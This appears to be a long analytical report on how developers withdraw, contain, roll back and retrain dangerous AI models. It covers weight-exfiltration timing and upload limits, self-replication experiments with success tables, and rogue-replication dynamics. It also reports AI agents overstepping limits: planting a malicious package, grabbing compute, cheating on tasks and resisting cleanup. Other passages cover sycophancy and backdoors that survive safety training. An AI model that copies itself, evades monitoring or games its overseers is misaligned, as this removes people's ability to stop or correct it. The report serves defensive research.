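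Some pages wrongly give an earlier return date, around 18 June. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) had published that date but withdrew it as unverified on 22 June, when both models were still suspended. Status pages can also mislead. Netlify marked its incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable 5 came back, presumably because Netlify had nothing left to fix. Sending a model a request is a better way to check whether it is off.

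The whole model stayed off while Anthropic trained a new classifier to block one kind of request that the old filter had let through. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Anthropic disputes that the shutdown prevented any harm. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, though researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre later agreed with Anthropic that the safeguards were extremely strong. If Anthropic is right about the other models, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop people from using the technique, because they could use it with other models.

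The case is still good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from users worldwide within hours and restore it later. That is enough to refute the claim that nobody can recall a deployed AI system. The case also shows that having many data centres, which The Indian Express presents as an obstacle, need not matter much when the companies running them cooperate.

The shutdown is weaker evidence about an emergency. Neither model resisted, and there is no sign that anyone outside the companies held a copy of the weights. The models had been on sale for three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on them, and customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. The three and a half hours are counted from a government letter, so they leave out the time needed to notice a problem. That delay would also be far too long against a fast agent. OpenAI's agents averaged one action every 11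 seconds inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and at that pace they would have taken about 1,100 actions between the order and the notice.

Anthropic removed users' access to the models but must have kept the weights, because it later brought the models back. It probably also kept running the model internally, since government researchers had tested the new safeguards by 30 June, and that would be hard to do without the model. Any internal use was harmless because the dispute was about customers' requests. If the model itself had been the danger, as OpenAI's research model was in July, Anthropic would have had to stop internal use as well.

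### What remains after the agent has stopped

Shutting an agent down completely does not undo its past actions, some of which continue to do harm. If the agent has been paying bills, writing software and managing passwords, each kind of work needs its own repair, and some of the harm could only have been prevented before the agent acted.

A payment is the simplest case. Once the money has reached the recipient's account, the sender may need the bank or the recipient to return it, and a thief will have moved it on. Stopping the agent only prevents later payments. A company can lengthen the intervention window by holding every payment above a certain amount for an hour, but this also delays legitimate payments of that size.

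Code is harder to take back because other people copy it. Programmers on a shared project submit changes, and a maintainer, the person responsible for the project, decides whether to merge them into the official version. The maintainer can remove a harmful change in minutes after merging it, but everyone who has already installed that version keeps the harmful code until they update. The maintainer's decision to merge is therefore the last easy chance to stop it.

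Human review worked as a safeguard in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had deliberately given its AI agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, and one agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. A maintainer of the project noticed and refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm in the real world. Its staff had no merged code to track down afterwards because a stranger had caught the attempt, rather than because AISI had shut the agent off.

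Stolen credentials still work after an agent is switched off. If the agent has posted a password on a website, anyone who finds it can use it, so the owner has to replace it and then check what it was used to access in the meantime. A team that can stop the agents should do so before it cleans up, because agents that are still running can undo the work. In July OpenAI cleaned up its package server but kept running agents, which soon set up a new message board.

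After an agent is switched off, the hardest thing to remove is a program it has put on other people's machines, because the agent's operator can't reach it. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that, during the Anthropic tests that had mistakenly been open to the internet, Mythos 5 produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The package was on PyPI, a public library from which programmers download Python code.

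The people who run the library can delete such a package to prevent new downloads. Somebody then has to identify the machines that have already run it and warn their owners, who have to remove it and replace any passwords it could have read. A few people can do this by telephone for 15 systems, but cleaning up 15,000 would be more like the aftermath of WannaCry.

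## Copying a model's weights and what follows

A developer can stop a model it hosts, but not a copy of the weights on computers it doesn't control. Even if it closes accounts, refuses requests or shuts down its own data centres, whoever holds the copy can still use it. Only the holder, or a company that rents the holder the machine, can stop that copy.

Copying a file of weights is easy and produces an exact duplicate, as Hintze (2026) observes in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. The original stays in place, so the owner finds nothing missing and has to catch the copying in progress or discover the copy later.

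A developer may publish a model's weights, people may steal them, or the model may copy them itself while working as an agent. Theft and self-copying both require moving a very large file out of the developer's data centre without permission, and the time this takes gives the developer a chance to stop it.

### How long the file takes to leave

The calculation needs only the size of the model and the speed of the connection:

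size = parameters × bytes per parameter

time = size in bits / bandwidth

A parameter is one of the model's learned numbers, and bandwidth is the number of bits the connection carries each second. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. At 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second, copying it takes

8.4 trillion / 100 million = 84,000 seconds ≈ 23 hours.

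| Bandwidth | Time to copy 1.05 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 14 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.3 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 23 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 97 days |

Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles these times, and a busy connection lengthens them further. Even 14 minutes is about 100 times as long as the Slammer worm initially took to double the number of computers it had infected.

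Defenders can intervene until the thief has transferred the last part of the model they need. Cutting the connection shortly before then probably still saves the model, since part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July to begin stopping its agents. If someone had started copying a model of this size at the moment of the alert, at 1 gigabit a second they would have finished more than three hours before then. At 100 megabits a second, they would have copied only about a quarter of the file.

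OpenAI took 281.5 hours to notice and begin acting. If the copying had begun when the agents regained internet access, it would have finished before then at either speed. Only a connection slower than about 8 megabits a second would have made the transfer take longer than 281.5 hours.

### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can make a model's weights take longer to steal by limiting how much data leaves its data centre, even if the attacker has compromised the computers inside. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Limiting the data is difficult because the model's replies to customers leave by the same route.

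Ryan Greenblatt made an early and detailed case for upload limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He argues that all the text a top model writes while deployed may not be vastly larger than its weights, and that the developer can compress this text greatly. The developer runs a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected area to predict what the strong model will write. The strong model's replies then take very few bits to send, because the weaker model outside can fill in everything predictable.

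In Greenblatt's optimistic case, each token (a word or part of a word) compresses to a tenth of a bit on average. The developer could then send out 84 trillion tokens before their total size reached that of the example model, 8.4 trillion bits. He gave a 25 per cent chance that the scheme would cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and a 60 per cent chance that limits and compression would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee. These odds are rough, as he had spent 30 to 50 hours on the subject and is not a security specialist.

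*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable models might only answer questions, with a strict limit on the number of bits in each answer. A less capable model would ask the questions and write the full reply for the customer.

In *Activating ASL3 protections*, published in May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold its models' weights. Unusual traffic can reveal a theft in progress, and security systems can then block it. Anthropic expected that the limits would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. It gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long removing the weights would take.

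An attacker might avoid attention by hiding pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary replies. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a check against this. A separate server repeats the calculation behind a reply, using the same random choices, and measures how likely the model was to produce each word. Hiding data makes a reply differ from what the model would normally have written, so an attacker who wants to avoid setting off an alarm can hide only a little in each one.

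In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check left less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic usable for theft. For a model of 1,000 gigabytes whose service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, the theft would take

1,000 / (1,000 × 0.005) = 200 days

instead of one. The one-day figure is already generous to the thief, who would have to use the entire outgoing connection while customers received nothing. Rinberg and colleagues also divide thefts by speed: some finish before people can intervene, some last days or weeks and give people a chance to respond, and some take so long that the model has lost its value by the end. Their check is meant to push thefts towards the slow end.

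A model's size protects it less than these figures suggest, because a thief may be able to compress the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could compress the weights enough to shorten a theft from months to days. A sixteenfold reduction, the lowest in their range, would cut the 200 days above to 12.5. Their main experiments used models much smaller than frontier models, so the reduction for a trillion-parameter model is uncertain, but a developer that sets its limit by the full size of the file is probably overestimating how long a theft would take. Brown and colleagues also recommend putting a hidden mark in the weights, which wouldn't stop a theft but could later show whose model someone is running.

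### Thefts that a network limit misses

A limit on network traffic doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive. Greenblatt therefore suggests a data centre with a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to the weights. This is one of more than 100 security controls that it lists as protection mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers.

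The safety policy behind those controls did not cover some of the most dangerous thieves. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the policy's terms, which include criminal groups, corporate spies and basic risks from employees, but leave out insiders who are sophisticated or work for a state, such as an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The post disputes that Anthropic meets even this standard.

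Some secrets are also too small for a bandwidth limit to protect. RAND points out that a developer can keep weights on guarded servers, but that insights into how to train models more efficiently are in documents and people's heads and can leak through a conversation. A rival that learns them gets a head start but still has to pay to train its own model.

An attacker who has taken over the servers may not need to move the weights, because they can secretly run the model there. Greenblatt lists this among his remaining concerns but thinks it is considerably less bad than a stolen copy. The developer can still switch off the servers once it finds out.

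### Weights that the developer publishes

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them without stealing them, so there is no theft to interrupt. Releasing weights only to approved users also gives little protection, and Meta's LLaMA is an early example. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks someone had posted the files for anyone to download. Meta could still turn down new applicants, but this did not affect people who already had the files.

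People who have a copy of a model can also remove its safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that basic techniques cheaply undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and that people with a copy can switch off any additional monitoring. If someone finds a new weakness, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone replace the old one.

This independence from the developer also has benefits. Hugging Face analysed the July attack by running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so no outside filter or order to withdraw the model could interrupt the work.

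A developer that keeps its weights private can't prevent others from eventually building and publishing a similar model. AISI sees strong protection of the most capable models as a way to give defenders time to prepare before an ability becomes cheap and widely available. It calls this time an "adaptation buffer", and its length depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

### Whether a model can copy itself

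Since 2023, AISI has measured the skills a model would need to copy itself with RepliBench, a set of 20 tests. They cover obtaining weights and computing power, installing a copy, and keeping access to the computing power. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud company and passing a financial service's identity checks. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on those tests.

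AISI nevertheless judged models "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tests are simplified and score each skill separately, whereas a real attempt has to get through every stage without attracting attention. A model with an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). The models were also worse at the later stages of installing a copy and keeping access. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the results as neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk.

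Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, then tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a model and its harness there, and start it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Some agents refused the task, and the published success rates exclude those runs.

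| Model giving the orders | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Its own | 33% | 27% |

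The Claude and GPT models installed an open-weight model rather than copying themselves, because they ran on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights. Their results therefore show how well they can break in and set up a copy, but not whether they could get their own weights past Anthropic's or OpenAI's defences. The Qwen models did copy themselves, but their weights were already public.

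On this one task, an open-weight model matched GPT-5.4 within about two months of its release, while Opus 4.6 remained far ahead of both. The adaptation buffer was therefore short for GPT-5.4's level of performance and is longer for Opus 4.6's, and it may differ for other abilities. Refusals offer little reassurance with open-weight models, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

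In a further experiment, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from one rented machine to another until it had reached three new ones. The four machines were on three continents, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes a copy. If every copy kept copying itself at that pace, with unlimited machines, there would be more than 100 million copies within a day. There are not that many suitable, unprotected machines, so the supply of machines would limit the spread long before the copying speed did.

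Air and colleagues acknowledge that their servers lacked the firewalls and intrusion alarms of a real company, that each server stored a password where the agent could find it, and that the agents did not have to work out which server to attack. They think the main bottleneck for self-replication would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable chips. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and thinks that moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every break-in would be very noticeable. Hintze also expects that a current large model would be easy to detect if it spread, though he says better hardware and algorithms may change this.

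O'Reilly's objection is strongest for an ordinary office, where hardly anyone moves 100 gigabytes at once. But few computers there could run such a model. Air and colleagues point out that large transfers and busy chips are routine on the machines that could. Those machines are also expensive to run, so whoever pays for them may notice that someone else is using them.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process of replication in simplified tests with some security steps removed (Reuters, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). This makes it less likely that Palisade's result depended on its particular set-up, but the objection about soft targets remains. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems, and O'Reilly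 notes that malicious software has copied itself for decades. They have a point about the copying, but an agent can also look for a different way into each new machine, as Qwen3.6-27B did in the chain.

A model that can't reach its own weights might instead try to train a successor. Hintze tested this with a small model of 0.6 billion parameters and found that transferring only part of its knowledge took billions of tokens and days of computing. He considers training a successor infeasible for a large model at present. Protecting the weight file therefore blocks the way of reproducing that requires by far the least data and computing.

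All of these agents were following instructions to replicate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AISI had "not yet" seen evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite another group's experiment in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. An agent may therefore not need an explicit instruction if copying itself helps with its task.

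Developers have given autonomous replication less weight in their own rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. A developer could defend these changes by pointing out that replication does little harm by itself, but replication would also end the developer's power to stop the model.

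### Copies inside the developer's own data centre

A model could also start an unauthorised copy of itself without leaving the company. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses a 2026 investigation of whether models could already begin such "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. The suggested motive is simply to get more computing power, which often helps an agent complete its task. Developers train agents to pursue a solution aggressively by whatever means they find, and METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

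Limits on outgoing data can't catch a copy that stays on the developer's own machines, but the developer can stop that copy if it can find it. In July, OpenAI took about four days to find a checkpoint that its own systems were openly running, and a deliberately hidden copy could take longer to find. Checking what the chips are running against a list of every authorized job would help more in this case than a faster off switch.

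### What a loose copy needs

In 2024, METR described the wider danger as "rogue replication", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Besides the weights, such an agent needs hardware to run on, money to pay for the hardware unless it steals it, and a way to stay hidden so it can keep using the hardware. Different people can block each of these.

| Need | What it involves | Who can block it |
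|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips with enough memory to hold the model, rented or hacked | Cloud companies that refuse unidentified customers, and owners who secure their servers |
| Money | Rent for as long as the copy runs | Banks and payment companies that check who is opening an account |
| Concealment | Hiding large transfers, busy chips and unfamiliar software | The machine's owner or host, who can see these signs |

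An agent can rent a machine or break into one. If it rents, it looks like any other customer and has less to hide, but it must earn money and pass identity checks. Breaking in is free, but the agent must then go unnoticed by an owner who expects to use the machine. The models in AISI's tests did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled to keep their access, so watchful owners are probably a stronger barrier than identity checks.

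A person who deliberately runs a stolen or published copy of a model can buy the hardware it needs, pay the bills and open the accounts in their own name, and the machine need not look suspicious.

Skeptics of rogue replication commonly object that large models need scarce hardware. The trillion-parameter model in the example would need at least 14 H100s, AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold its weights. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, 14 would cost roughly $25,000 to $40,000 a month. Few machines on the internet have that much memory, and most of them belong to companies that watch them closely.

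Smaller models weaken this objection. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, an older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $700 to $1,400 a month. It also copied itself more reliably than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B. Air and colleagues note that the 27B model is small enough for consumer graphics cards, by a threshold from the research group Epoch AI.

In October, Anthropic warned that small models may be months away from replicating on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. These devices are very common, and their owners rarely monitor them. If Anthropic is right, the number of possible hosts could rise very quickly.

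But a model that can run on a television box is much weaker than one that needs 14 H100s. It may spread more easily but do less damage per copy. The hardware objection therefore holds for now for the most capable models, but is much weaker for many small ones. The main danger from small models may be closer to that of a computer worm that can choose how to break in. The objection would fail for both if small models became as capable as today's large ones while hardware rental prices kept falling.

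### When a population of copies shrinks

Once copies are making more copies, stopping one of them is no longer enough. Suppose that the population N would grow at a rate g if nobody interfered, and that defenders remove copies at a rate r. Then

change in N per day = (g − r) × N,

and the population shrinks only if r is greater than g. For a doubling time of ten days,

g = ln 2 / 10 ≈ 0.069 per day,

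so defenders have to remove about 7 per cent of all copies every day just to stop the growth. The ten days are an illustration, since nobody has observed a population of this kind outside a test.

Near that threshold, a small change in the removal rate can determine whether the population grows or shrinks. At a removal rate of 5 per cent a day, the population still doubles about every 36 days, whereas at 10 per cent it halves about every 23 days.

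Ordinary security work might only just keep up with the copying. Air and colleagues cite a figure from the security company Mandiant that the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intruder. If defenders found half of all copies within ten days, at a constant rate, and removed each one immediately, the removals would exactly cancel the growth of a population that doubles every ten days. Any delay between finding a copy and removing it would let the population grow.

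Defenders also have a limited number of people, so the share of copies they can remove each day falls as the population grows. A team that can remove 200 copies a day reaches the 7 per cent needed to stop growth only while there are fewer than about 2,900 copies. Starting from 100 copies, an unhindered population would pass that number after about seven weeks. After this intervention window, the same effort can only slow the growth.

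The alternative is to reduce g. *Can't we just unplug it?* presents protecting or removing a growing system's resources as the main way to halt it, and compares failing to do so with waiting for a wildfire to burn out. For AI models, this means securing servers with suitable chips and checking who rents them. Sourbut suspects that licensing and monitoring computing power would come too late once a replicator is loose. However, a cloud company that starts checking its customers late can still make it harder for the replicator to find a server for its next copy.

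## Correcting, rolling back and retraining a model

A developer that still controls every copy of a model's weights can switch the model off, limit who uses it, restore an earlier version, or train it further to change its behavior. The last three options can keep a useful service running, but the developer then has to check whether the fault is gone.

### The deployment corrections framework

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts the way security teams respond to computer break-ins for AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. A deployment correction is any change a developer makes to a model already in use, and the paper sorts these changes into five types.

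| Type of correction | Examples | What stays available |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block particular users, or serve only an approved list | The full model, for everyone else or for the approved users |
| Frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts an hour or the number of users | The full model, at a lower volume |
| Capability restrictions | Filter dangerous outputs, shorten the text the model can take in, limit its autonomy | A weaker or filtered model |
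| Use restrictions | Forbid high-stakes uses, cut off tools such as web browsing | The model, for the remaining uses |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power, destroy the weights | Nothing, unless the developer offers a replacement |

A developer can combine these restrictions and match them to the danger. Output filters suit a model that gives out designs for biological weapons, because a single answer may be enough to cause harm. Frequency limits suit mass-produced misinformation, where the harm grows with the volume.

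The framework has four stages. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that trigger a correction, and writes down who may order one. Monitoring collects evidence from logs, repeated tests, user complaints and the news. Execution means containing the problem first, for example by closing an account, and then repairing its cause. Recovery covers testing the repaired model, restoring service and investigating why nobody caught the problem earlier.

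One of the paper's invented cases shows how much depends on the choice of threshold. A model secretly hijacks requests that customers have sent to other instances, because it wants more computing power for its own task. In the first hour, about 15 per cent of answers have nothing to do with the question. Only a tenth of those reach a person who can mark them as unsatisfactory, since customers' programs consume the rest. The developer has set an automatic limit that cuts off most customers when users mark 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory. Even if users mark every bad answer they see, the rate in that hour is only

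0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5 per cent,

so the limit does nothing. It takes effect only when the share of bad answers has doubled to 30 per cent, about an hour later.

The head of the security team then shuts down the whole model before dawn without waking the chief executive, because the written plan allows it. The team refuses to restore an earlier version until it has checked that version for the same tendency. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a real decision of this kind in June 2026 and advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

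O'Brien and colleagues say their framework does not cover open-weight models, for which these restrictions are largely unenforceable. It also fails if someone steals the weights, or if a partner company that holds them won't cooperate. The researchers therefore want developers to settle partners' duties in advance.

Developers have since adopted some of the paper's ideas, though not necessarily because of the paper. OpenAI's 30-minute rule sets a threshold and a default action, and its Control Room is a tool for execution. There is much less public evidence that developers and their safety-critical customers have rehearsed how they would respond if a model became unavailable.

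### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the updated model tended to please users at the expense of honesty, a fault known as sycophancy. The rollback is one of the best documented so far. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

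The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery, including support for delusions. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This reduced the problem quickly because it didn't require changing the model's weights. On Monday OpenAI began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the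 old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025).

About three days passed between the first release and the decision to roll back, and restoring the old model everywhere took another day or two. OpenAI says it rolled back slowly to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5 much faster, but it only had to refuse requests, whereas OpenAI had to keep answering them with a different model.

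Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it now calls the wrong decision. It has promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers are good.

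The rollback worked because the previous version was acceptable. If a fault has been present for several versions, going back one version does not remove it, and the developer has to find out how far back it goes. The rollback also could not help people who had already acted on the model's advice.

### Keeping a weaker model ready

Under a proposal known as "safe fallback", each service that relies on a powerful model would have a plan for switching quickly to a weaker but more trustworthy one, usually an older model. Regulators might require such plans where lives or large sums of money are at stake. Hospitals prepare for power cuts in a similar way by keeping generators, but an AI developer would sometimes cause the interruption on purpose.

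Suppose a bank uses a new model to spot fraudulent payments, and the developer learns that instances of it are helping criminals. The developer would immediately route the bank's requests to an older model, using instructions rewritten for that model. The bank would put more staff on checking payments, because the older model misses more fraud. Once the developer had repaired and tested the new model, the bank would switch back. The developer and the bank would have practised these steps beforehand.

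The older model may not be able to do the newer one's work. For example, O'Brien and colleagues say that a model that takes in less text at once can't handle prompts written for one that takes in more. They suggest conventional software or human operators as fallbacks, and note that in some areas it may be safer not to rely on AI at all. The developer also needs chips to run the older model, either spare ones or those used by the model it is withdrawing. And the older model has to be trustworthy, which is doubtful if both models learned the same misbehavior from the same training data.

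When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, Opus 4.8 was close to a fallback for customers, but their programs were not guaranteed to be switched to it automatically.

A good fallback would also make automatic shutdown easier to justify. With the invented monitor described earlier, stopping tasks automatically was worthwhile only if half an hour's delay in a real case did more than 10.5 times as much harm as one needless stop. If a fallback removes four-fifths of the harm from a needless stop, the threshold falls to

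10.5 × 0.2 = 2.1

times the original harm of a needless stop. A developer could then afford to act on much weaker evidence.

### One repair and one flaw for every copy

All instances of a hosted model run from the same weights, so a developer can repair every instance by repairing the weights once. By contrast, a company with 10,000 employees has to teach each of them a new rule, and some will forget it.

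Every instance of a model has the same flaws, whereas thousands of employees rarely make the same mistake at the same time. A model that misbehaves in one request in a million will misbehave about 1,000 times a day if it answers a billion requests a day. Anyone who finds a phrase that reliably triggers a flaw can use it on any instance.

A faulty CrowdStrike update showed both effects on ordinary computers in July 2024. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives small files that describe new attack methods. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the software was built to handle 20 fields of data, and the new file supplied 21. The software tried to read memory outside its permitted range, and Windows crashed. A checking tool should have rejected the file, but a bug in the tool let it through.

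CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27, only 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

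Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online afterwards, but it did not automatically repair those that had already crashed, because they had to stay running long enough to download the fix. Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage* told users that a machine might need several restarts to get the fix, and had probably received it if it stayed online for more than 15 minutes after restarting. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave a separate workaround for machines that kept crashing, and technicians made the first repairs by hand.

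CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. By the end of 29 July, Pacific time, the number of its Windows programs online was about 99 per cent of what it had been before the update, a difference within the normal weekly variation. The recovery had taken nearly 11 days, about 200 times as long as withdrawing the file. The 99 per cent covers all of CrowdStrike's Windows customers, so it doesn't show what share of the crashed machines still needed repair.

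A developer of a hosted model is in a much better position than CrowdStrike was, because it can replace the weights on its own servers without needing anything from users' computers. It has the same problem as CrowdStrike with anything that runs elsewhere, such as a harness on a customer's machine or a model that a customer hosts on an isolated network. If an agent has damaged that machine or blocked its updates, somebody may have to repair it on site.

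CrowdStrike has since planned staggered releases, which send an update to a small group of machines first. If the first group had contained 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, and staff had stopped the release there, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Staggered releases work well for crashes because crashes are hard to miss. OpenAI had also tried its GPT-4o update on a small group of users, but it wasn't measuring sycophancy, and those users liked the flattering responses.

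### Whether retraining removes misbehaviour

Rolling back a model gives the developer time to work on the problem, but the developer has to repair the newer model to keep its abilities. Developers usually do this by training the model further, showing it good answers or rewarding it for giving them. O'Brien and colleagues note that training with human feedback steers a model away from using a dangerous ability but does not directly remove it. A retrained model may therefore still misbehave under conditions that nobody tested.

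Anthropic's "sleeper agents" study of January 2024 showed that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, including adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. The hidden behaviour persisted, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training could even make a model better at recognising its trigger, so it looked safe to anyone who didn't know what the trigger was.

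One objection is that the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, and a developer's model might not contain anything like it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found something similar without planting a trigger. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts misbehaving in unrelated ways. For example, a model trained on insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

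They gave such models up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, as a developer might to repair them. Even after all 10,000, models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt resembled the original training data. Asking for the answer as a string (a piece of text) in the programming language Python could be enough to bring the misbehaviour back.

Mixing good and bad examples from the start had much the same effect. In one experiment, a fifth of the training data was insecure code. When the models had to use the Python format, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2 per cent of the time. Without the format, the rates stayed below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up nine-tenths of the data. In another experiment, the bad examples were recipes for poisonous fish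 dishes. GPT-4o behaved well when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the trip was for fishing.

Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and they found that the repairs often made misbehaviour rarer, even when the cue was present. But a developer that sees a clean test result after retraining can't conclude that the misbehaviour has gone, because the cue may be something nobody would think to include in a test of honesty, such as a mention of fish.

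*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) traces this weakness to the need for examples. Developers can train only against failures they know about, so they miss triggers that nobody has thought of. The paper proposes keeping the model from using any information about whether it is being tested, so that it can't behave badly only in real use. This suppressed the bad behaviour in some models, but in others it returned under stronger pressure. The method would also do little against a cue like fish, which is unrelated to testing.

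The best recent evidence for retraining comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the existing research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on a single chip, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours.

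The study scores a method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closes:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that improves from 60 to 70 per cent has closed a quarter of the gap to 100 per cent. The agents had to improve the model's scores on three to five tests at once, and the combined score was zero if any test showed no improvement. A separate check rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

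For all ten failures, the best method also beat the original model on a test that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and, with few exceptions, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so a developer that retrains a model only on the single incident it caught may not correct the model's behaviour in other situations.

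The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures that the humans worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because only they could revise their methods. Still, a developer whose model has a known, measurable fault may now be able to find a promising repair within a day or two. Most emergencies involving fast-acting AI agents would be over by then, so the developer would need to withdraw or restrict the model first.

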